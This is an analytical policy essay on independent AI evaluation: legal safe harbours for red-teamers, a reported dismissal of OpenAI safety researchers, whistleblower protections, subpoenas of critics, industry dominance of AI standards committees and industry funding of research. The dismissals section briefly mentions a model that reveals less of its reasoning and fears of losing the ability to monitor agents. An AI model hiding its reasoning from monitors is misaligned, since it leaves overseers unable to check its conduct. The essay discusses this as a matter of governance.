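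A small risk of a lawsuit can be enough to stop a researcher's work, even if developers never sue anyone. If a researcher sees a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000 to defend, the expected cost is $10,000, for a test that may earn nothing.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, asks developers to make two promises to people who do safety research in good faith and report it responsibly. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them for that research, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Researchers need both, since a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who can no longer reach the model. A university or another trusted body could vet applicants to stop criminals from posing as researchers, so that the developer does not choose who evaluates it.

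Developers can make these promises immediately, but a contractual safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If a tester's AI agent strays onto another company's website, that company can still sue. A law could protect testers against more parties. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop private lawsuits or clearly cover tests for problems other than security, such as dangerous medical advice.

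Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbours for auditors as well as researchers who follow established best practice. They also warn against leaving a gap in liability. If a careless auditor let thieves steal a dangerous model, for example, blanket immunity could leave the victims with nobody to sue. A safe harbour should therefore cover testing but not negligent handling of what the tester learns. It also doesn't give evaluators a right to see unreleased models, so they still need the cooperation of the developer and its staff for much of their work.

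### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak say the company told them the reason was their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information.

The dispute began with a leak to The Information, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI's security team then questioned several employees and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected that the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. It also found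 that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking anything to The Information.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his objection that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible with Greenblatt, but says OpenAI had authorised the contact and that he removed company secrets first.

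Wang's case is different. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave was repeated access to an executive's email. Wang had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access. Wang opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it and says nobody else learned its contents. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from OpenAI's research leaders. They said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's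 outlined in the letter" that the three had published, but did not describe it. OpenAI also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what information OpenAI meant. The company had a legitimate reason to look for the leak. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried that the report could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor, the outcome the three researchers were trying to prevent. But OpenAI has publicly accused them of a breach it will not specify, and they say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*,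 Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The dismissals can harm evaluations even if OpenAI was right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. An employee who doesn't know why three colleagues were dismissed will probably say less than the rules allow. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company show which rule an employee had broken.

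The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. It did not, and METR was among the evaluators that signed agreements in November. But under those agreements, evaluators can speak only to certain people and have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz notes that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

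The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It could also expose the employee, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard to get it confirmed, and only a few people may have known. The developer could reduce this risk by agreeing in the contract not to try to identify the source or discipline anyone for answering an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope. The contract could also let the evaluator interview any contact whom the developer dismisses during the work.

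### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower law probably did not protect Balesni and Korbak for what they told outsiders. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explains in Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that California protects employees who report to the government, law enforcement or others within their company. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

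SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Employees without such a role must rely on more general laws.

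Internal reports help only if somebody acts on them. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the company's newest models. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

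SB 53's special protection does not extend to contractors, who do much of the industry's testing. Former employees can no longer be fired, but they may still fear a lawsuit. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, covered both groups. SB 53's exclusion of contractors matters more now that evaluators work inside developers' offices. METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic's employees, so SB 53 would probably not help them if they lost their access for reporting a danger to the state.

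AB 1405 protects an auditor's own employees only when they report that the auditor has broken the registry law. They can report to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the registry. Technology trade groups called these protections unnecessary because existing law already covered people who report wrongdoing, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. One of the laws they cited, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, mainly concerns listed companies, and few AI evaluators are listed. A junior analyst who watches a manager soften a report is one of the few people who could prove it, so protecting that analyst makes softening more likely to be detected, even without inspections.

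Bullock's doubts about protecting disclosures to private groups are partly justified. Anyone can call themselves a safety organisation, and a secret about model design could be worth billions to a competitor. Legislators could answer much of this objection by protecting only what employees tell a state-recognised auditor to which the developer has already given access. Such an auditor would owe the developer confidentiality and could lose its recognition for a leak. Under that rule, an employee could answer the auditor's questions but would gain no right to send documents to a friend at another organisation.

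### Legal demands on critical non-profits

Organisations that criticise developers without working for them can face legal pressure too. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its court case with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop its conversion into a more conventional company. NBC News counted at least seven recipients.

One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics, and denied that Musk funded Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for the names of journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had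 talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief that supported Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know who was behind the groups that opposed it. That justifies questions about Musk's money, but it is a much weaker reason to demand messages about a state safety bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the affair did not look great.

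A large company can send such a demand at little cost, but a group with a handful of staff may need weeks and a lawyer to answer it. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute. Courts can narrow or cancel excessive demands, but the recipient must first pay a lawyer to ask them to. A shared legal defence fund with many donors would let small groups contest demands instead of giving in.

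Evaluators' notes may identify employees who spoke to them in confidence, and a subpoena could reveal those names to the employer. An evaluation agreement could bar the developer from seeking such records in unrelated lawsuits, and evaluators could avoid recording names they do not need.

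## How standards bodies are dominated, and how they can be balanced

Even an honest auditor with secure funding, good access and well-protected staff will certify weak practice if the standard demands little.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A certificate under it confirms that a company has certain management procedures, including some for handling risk. But according to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the standard covers risks to the organisation, whereas the EU's AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore properly hold a certificate for risk procedures that protect only its own profits.

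Even a standard with the right definition can be weak if it prescribes steps instead of results. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, includes an example from Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standards work. He says a company can complete every required step for finding and reducing bias in its training data, comply with the law and still sell a system that discriminates.

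### From proposal to vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together in a committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, many of them private organisations that companies pay to join. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. It writes standards for the "high-risk" systems in the EU's AI Act, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. General-purpose models fall under the EU's Code of Practice instead, but some of the companies that build them take part in JTC 21.

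| Step | SC 42 (international) | JTC 21 (European) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or partner organisation proposes a project, and countries vote on starting it | The Commission requests standards on particular subjects |
| Drafting | Experts write the text in a working group, led by a convenor | The same, sometimes starting from an international standard |
| Comments | National bodies send comments on the draft | Anyone can comment through a national body |
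| Vote | Two-thirds of participating countries must approve, with at most a quarter of all votes against | National bodies hold a formal vote |
| Legal effect | None, unless a government or contract adopts the standard | The Commission reviews the standard and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal |

Once the Commission cites a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but most will choose the standard because it is easier.

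A well-funded company can gain influence long before the vote. Shrishak says working groups often begin with a blank page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft. Everyone else then has to argue for each change. In JTC 21, more than a third of the standards in progress closely resembled existing international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of those international standards. Six of the editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM.

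Meetings favour people whose employers pay for their time. A national committee may list over a hundred members, but an officer of one such committee estimated that about twenty follow the work and at most five write the text. An expert from a non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

Working groups usually seek consensus instead of counting votes. The convenor decides when the group has reached consensus, and so has a lot of influence. In January 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and staff of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of its working groups. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A head of delegation has to present the agreed national position, but can choose how strongly to argue for it.

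A company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each of them. Several insiders said it can also pay consultants to attend where it has no office, and consultants don't have to reveal their clients. One expert described apparent agreement among people from seven countries who turned out to "all have the same line manager".

Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, just before the EU adopted the AI Act, though hosting a meeting is weaker evidence of influence than supplying the draft. The Commission replied that the national body in the host country chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next meeting.

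### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from identifying one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as members, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. It interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. It identified 143 members, 54 of whom worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. It also counted the members of three national committees that publish their lists.

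| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 30 people | – | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

In its first reply, in January 2025, the Commission did not dispute the industry majority. It called the majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and said that JTC 21 had more civil society experts than committees for other product safety laws. It also said the committee had more than 200 registered experts, which means the search had missed at least 57. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members, industry and consultancies would make up 39% of them if none of the missing 57 came from those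 groups, and 68% if all of them did.

A year later, the European Commission gave a different picture in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The February 2026 reply cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply does not give a response rate, and the results are on a platform that only committee members and some officials can open.

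The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample called themselves independent, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%. Neither count can show who controls the committee until consultants have to name their clients.

A count of members measures the weight of the industry as a whole better than that of any single company. Microsoft had four current employees among the 143 members, less than 3%. If Microsoft had a large influence, it came from editing drafts and leading delegations.

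### The dispute over quality management

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to an expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21, large US technology companies pushed for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard at SC 42 and was also the editor for JTC 21's work on quality management.

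The committee did not give the companies what they wanted. It agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled that the international standard did not meet the Act's requirements. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It was the first standard to gain legal effect under the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

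However, the argument delayed the start of this work by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay. They offered no proof, but delay did help companies that were not ready to comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to give standards bodies more time, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Most of these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI safety components in products from August 2028. A company can therefore gain from prolonging an argument over a standard, even if it loses.

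### Microsoft's campaign for OOXML

Microsoft's campaign for Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, shows how one company could influence the national votes. Governments had begun to prefer document formats that any software could use, and ISO had approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006. Microsoft took OOXML to Ecma International, an industry standards body, which approved it that December. Ecma then submitted it to ISO and IEC through a fast-track procedure for finished standards, which gave national bodies a few months to assess more than 6,000 pages.

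In Sweden, more than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before its August 2007 vote on OOXML and helped to produce a large majority in favour. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft said the offer was one employee's mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the vote on the narrower ground that one participant had voted twice. It had no time to hold another vote, so Sweden abstained.

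Around ten countries also became participating members of the responsible ISO/IEC committee in the months before the international ballot, which gave their votes more weight. Most of them voted yes. OOXML still failed the first ballot, but passed after countries had a chance to change their votes.

| Test (abstentions excluded) | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| At least two-thirds of participating members in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
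| No more than a quarter of all votes against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

In the first ballot, OOXML fell five votes short on the first test and failed the second by one vote. Before the second ballot, delegates met in Geneva for five days and settled most of about 1,000 proposed changes without discussing them individually. National bodies then had a month to reconsider their votes, but had no complete revised text to work from. Norway's standards body voted yes although most of its expert committee was opposed, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned.

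Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The management boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals in August 2008, and the two organisations published the standard that November. ISO and IEC later changed the fast-track rules so that countries could vote on a revised text after such a meeting. The change fixed one procedural fault but left national bodies free to decide who could join and how soon a new member could vote.

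Microsoft's opponents also campaigned hard. IBM, which backed OpenDocument, lobbied national bodies against OOXML, and some countries changed their votes because Ecma had accepted their technical corrections. OOXML's final approval therefore doesn't prove that Microsoft bought the result. The Swedish episode does show how cheaply a company could fill a national committee when new members could vote as soon as they joined.

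A dispute over AI safety standards might lack an opponent as rich as IBM. OOXML threatened IBM's business, so the company had reason to read all 6,000 pages. A weak standard for testing dangerous models could save every AI developer money, so its only opponents might be a few academics and non-profits.

### Why industry has to take part

Excluding companies would be the wrong response. The Commission points out that its own advisory groups require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that the same rule would bar AI providers from JTC 21. The committee would then lose the people who know how companies build these systems and which requirements they could meet. Companies also have to use the finished standards, and an unworkable requirement may produce only paperwork.

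Standards bodies need industry's knowledge more when they write standards for frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, contrasts these models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. That program has one task, so its testers can list in advance what might go wrong, but a general-purpose model has too many possible uses and abilities for anyone to write a complete list. Developers have seen which tests fail and which safeguards users get around, and much of that knowledge is not public.

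Companies' expertise is a strong reason to let them propose and criticise text, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should accept. An engineer can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but whether one failure in a thousand is acceptable is not an engineering question. Committees could ask industry experts for the estimate and let legislators, or a group without a commercial majority, set the limit.

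### Limits on any one group's votes

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, has long used the benchmark that no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on other committees.

The one-third limit would be hard for JTC 21 to meet. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample of 143 people on the committee, 78 came from industry and consultancies. To keep them all, the committee would need 156 people from elsewhere, 91 more than the 65 in the sample. Otherwise it would have to turn companies away. Limiting votes is easier than limiting seats, because every company could still attend and contribute.

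But countries cast the final votes in JTC 21, and companies shape those votes in the national committees, so a limit would have to apply in each national committee, not only in the European one. A company and its subsidiaries would also have to count as one member, and consultants would have to count with the clients who pay them. Otherwise the largest companies could get around the limit most easily.

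An unbalanced vote can also overturn a balanced committee's decision later. In 1980, expert panels at the US National Fire Protection Association had approved a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes then recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, which rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt one of the steel companies from liability under competition law. A waiting period before new members can vote would have prevented this, as it would have in Sweden.

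Limiting companies to one-third of the votes also does not stop them from blocking a standard. If approval needs two-thirds of the votes, a group with exactly a third needs only one more vote to block it. Vote limits therefore work best at preventing companies from passing a standard that is too weak, and need a deadline or a fallback in case no standard is agreed.

### Paid participation

EU law gives small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions a right to representation in European standards work. Each has one main organisation that receives EU money to represent it, but none of these four organisations can vote on the final standard.

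| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65m |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37m |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €0.83m |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €0.37m |

The total is about €4.2 million a year and covers standards for every industry, from toys to building materials. If one specialist costs €100,000 a year, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that experts typically pay for their own travel to meetings.

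Even these sums have bought some influence. SBS convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, three of the most important subjects in the Commission's request. An ETUC representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The Commission says ECOS does little more than monitor the AI work. This may be because its remit is environmental, but ECOS also complains in *EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) that civil society faces barriers to meaningful participation.

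Small firms can at best partly offset the influence of large companies. They often want simpler and cheaper rules than Microsoft does, and they lose when a standard suits only companies with large compliance departments. But they are also businesses that have to follow the standard, so they may side with the large companies against consumers on a question such as how much bias to tolerate.

The funding also covers only European work. The four organisations have no automatic place in the ISO and IEC committees, where much of the first draft may originate. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that taking part there as well would roughly double the work. Public money would achieve the most if it paid a few specialists to write early drafts at SC 42, instead of sending more people to comment on nearly finished ones in Europe.

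In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standards. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that it would strengthen standards bodies' duty to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. National bodies would also have to cut the cost of taking part for small firms, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, welcomed the aims but called for stronger representation of small firms. Lower fees would help non-profits too. At the *Expert hearing* held by the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, an ETUC adviser named fees as a barrier for non-commercial groups. But attending meetings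 costs far more than joining, so a discount without a grant would change little.

### Open drafts and published comments

If a standards body published each draft, the comments on it and each commenter's employer, outsiders could trace a weak clause to the company that asked for it. They could also see when experts from several countries worked for the same firm.

European practice is much more closed. The public can comment on a finished draft, but JTC 21's minutes and working documents are not public, and even the Commission says the membership list it can access does not show members' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 and asked for the same rules to apply as for the Commission's expert groups, including published affiliations and minutes.

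The Commission objected that draft standards are not yet law, so the court ruling that gave the public free access to approved standards doesn't apply to them. It also argued that releasing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell standards. The commercial argument may weaken, because the October proposal would create public repositories of standards developed under EU law. It was never a strong reason to hide participants' employers, since people buy standards for their content, which a list of employers wouldn't reveal.

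The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration, and that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested ways for the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open. Her suggestions are not binding, but the new law could make some of them compulsory.

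Openness has drawbacks. Engineers may speak less freely about their employers' problems if their comments become public. Publishing names, employers and proposed changes, but not a transcript of every discussion, would mostly avoid this. A company that wants to delay a standard can also submit thousands of comments, so someone independent has to sort them. OOXML drew so many comments that delegates could discuss only a fraction of them, although critics had found plenty of genuine faults.

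### When the Commission writes the rules itself

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can adopt "common specifications" if standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate work. Companies that follow these specifications get the same legal benefit as those that follow a standard. This power can discourage delay and weak drafting, because a company that blocks a reasonable text risks getting one it had no part in writing.

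The threat of common specifications works only if companies believe it. In February 2026 the Commission said it was worried about JTC 21's delays but was not planning common specifications, and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A few months later the EU postponed the legal duties, so companies had little reason to fear a late standard. The October proposal clarifies when the Commission may use common specifications and sets clearer deadlines. It is meant to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, which is still slow for AI.

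The Commission would need skilled people to carry out the threat. Seven of its officials are registered as observers at JTC 21, and about a dozen reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. They found, among other problems, that the drafts had the wrong level of detail. Writing a replacement takes more expertise than finding such faults, and the Commission might have to turn to the same companies for it.

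*Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, warns that nobody has settled who owns the copyright when a specification draws on existing standards. It also warns of fragmentation and uncertainty if the EU extends the use of common specifications before reforming the wider system. A specification can replace industry's control with a government's, so it should go through the same open comment process as a standard.

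### Competing sources of standards

Several organisations now write AI standards outside the traditional committees. Evaluators, for example, wrote AEF-1, which sets conditions for their own work. Competition between standards can help when one committee is slow or captured. But if the law treats every standard equally, developers can choose the most lenient one, just as they can choose a lenient auditor. Suppose auditors using three standards would find 90%, 70% and 50% of serious security weaknesses. A developer that wanted an easy audit would choose the third. If the state recognised only standards that enabled auditors to find at least 80%, the developer would have to use the first, and any new standard would have to meet the same threshold.

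NIST, the US standards institute, has tried to change who writes the first draft of a standard. Under its "zero drafts" project, announced in March 2025, it collects public input, writes as complete a draft as it can and hands it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States at SC 42. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) covered one of the first two topics, with comments due by 12 September 2025. A university or non-profit could comment by email without paying a membership fee or attending a meeting, and its submission became part of the public record.

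After the handover, NIST expects to have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. Companies with staff on INCITS/AI and SC 42 can then rewrite the draft, and the countries on SC 42 can decline to take it up. The project therefore makes only the first step fairer. NIST also planned a general framework without detailed prescriptions, because methods for testing AI were changing too quickly. Such a framework is sensible for engineers choosing a test, but it would give an auditor little basis for failing a developer.

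In response, the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI, to draw on practices like those in the Forum's technical reports, and to feed the result into SC 42's work. One of those reports is about third-party assessments, so developers were proposing how outsiders should assess them. If NIST and SC 42 agreed, a practice that began inside a few companies could become an international standard, and later a European one. This route is proper and the Forum's letter is public, but the cover of the final standard would name only ISO and IEC.

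The Forum wants standards to explain "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Measuring marginal risk keeps evaluators from counting information that anyone can find in a library as a danger of the model. It could also let a gradual rise in danger go unchallenged. If each new model is 20% more dangerous than the one before, and evaluators compare each only with its predecessor, no single increase looks alarming, even though the danger has roughly doubled after four (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). A committee with independent members could keep the comparison but have evaluators compare every model with the same baseline.

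| Source | Who pays | Who approves the text | Who can adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST zero drafts | US taxpayers | NIST at first, then the countries on SC 42 | SC 42, if the US committee proposes it |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Developers | The Forum, drawing on consensus among its member firms | Member firms; NIST and others can borrow from them |
| JTC 21 standards | Mainly participants' employers and national bodies, with some EU grants | National bodies, then the Commission | Any company that wants the legal benefit under the AI Act |

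Guidelight AI Standards offers another route, which is to draft standards that a legislature can adopt directly. California's November 2026 report calls for baseline standards and cites Guidelight's work approvingly. Wiblin thinks Guidelight has produced the best draft of such standards so far. California could adopt good text much faster this way than by waiting for SC 42, and no committee of developers would have to agree. But a small drafting group can also have sponsors and blind spots. Before the state turns any of Guidelight's text into law, it should require Guidelight to disclose its funders and how it approves its drafts, and give both developers and their critics time to comment.

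## Money and computing power for public-interest research

Non-profits and academics can challenge a weak draft standard only if someone pays for the research behind their objections. University groups, policy institutes, watchdogs and makers of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI models) do this research without a contract from any developer, so no client can dismiss them. But they still need money, computing power and staff, which AI companies have plenty of.

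### How funding shapes the questions

A sponsor can influence a field by choosing which studies to fund, without altering any results. If researchers propose 50 studies of what AI models do well and 50 of how they fail, and a company pays for 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second, readers will find four times as much work on strengths as on failures, even if every researcher reports honestly.

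*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of research with tobacco companies'. By 1986, the tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking. The people in charge of the grants, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. The motive became public only through documents released in lawsuits. Abdalla and Abdalla have no comparable documents about technology companies, and don't claim that these companies set out to distort research. They argue that applicants will adapt their proposals to a funder's views even if the funder never asks them to.

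Joint appointments can have a similar effect. The Vector Institute in Toronto gets about a third of its money from industry, and its faculty has included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Abdalla and Abdalla found that the institute had said little about ethical issues at its funders, though they acknowledge that the funding may not be the reason.

Most academics also lack the hardware and data for large-scale work. They borrow both from companies, which can then decide which projects go ahead, as *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) explains. Free model credits can have a less obvious influence on which models get tested. If testing a model costs $10,000, a group with $20,000 can test two models. If one developer then gives it $100,000 in credits, it can run ten more tests, all on that developer's models. That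 developer may then attract more criticism than one that gives nothing and escapes attention.

Doctoral students who hope to move to industry have a reason to choose topics that companies value. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites earlier work which found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

### How common these ties are

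Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether the 267 tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from, or worked for, any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They searched the professors' websites for this information.

| Professors with enough information online | Had received a grant or award from these companies | Had any financial tie, including student funding and past jobs |
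|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those with a recent paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 52% excludes 118 professors whose websites had too little information to classify them. If none of them had received a grant or award, the true share would be 29%, and if all of them had, it would be 73%. The published figure is probably too high, because one listed grant was enough to count a professor as funded, but ruling out funding required a fairly complete CV. The figures are also no evidence that companies singled out ethicists, since 58% of all the professors who worked on AI had received such money.

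Later research found similar ties among language-processing researchers. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) examined people who published at ACL 2022, a leading conference in the field. Of the faculty members with information online, 66% had received industry funding. The share was 72% in the United States and 38% in Europe. The gap was smaller among students, of whom 65% in Europe and 81% in the United States had received industry funding or done an internship.

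Gnewuch and Ruas counted papers instead of people and got a much lower figure. They analysed 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences and found that about 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged industry funding. A professor with one company grant may write many papers without using it, so both figures can be right. About 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies backed better-equipped researchers. The data leave out NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, and stop in 2022.

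### Whether sponsors change conclusions

Medicine has much better evidence on whether money affects findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviews 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. A ratio above 1 in the table means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
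|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | – |

A ratio of 1.34 implies that if 50 of 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a product, 67 of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The company-sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better at hiding from participants who was getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks miss whatever causes the difference. A company might, for example, compare its drug with a weak alternative. It might also pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work, in which case part of the gap would not be bias.

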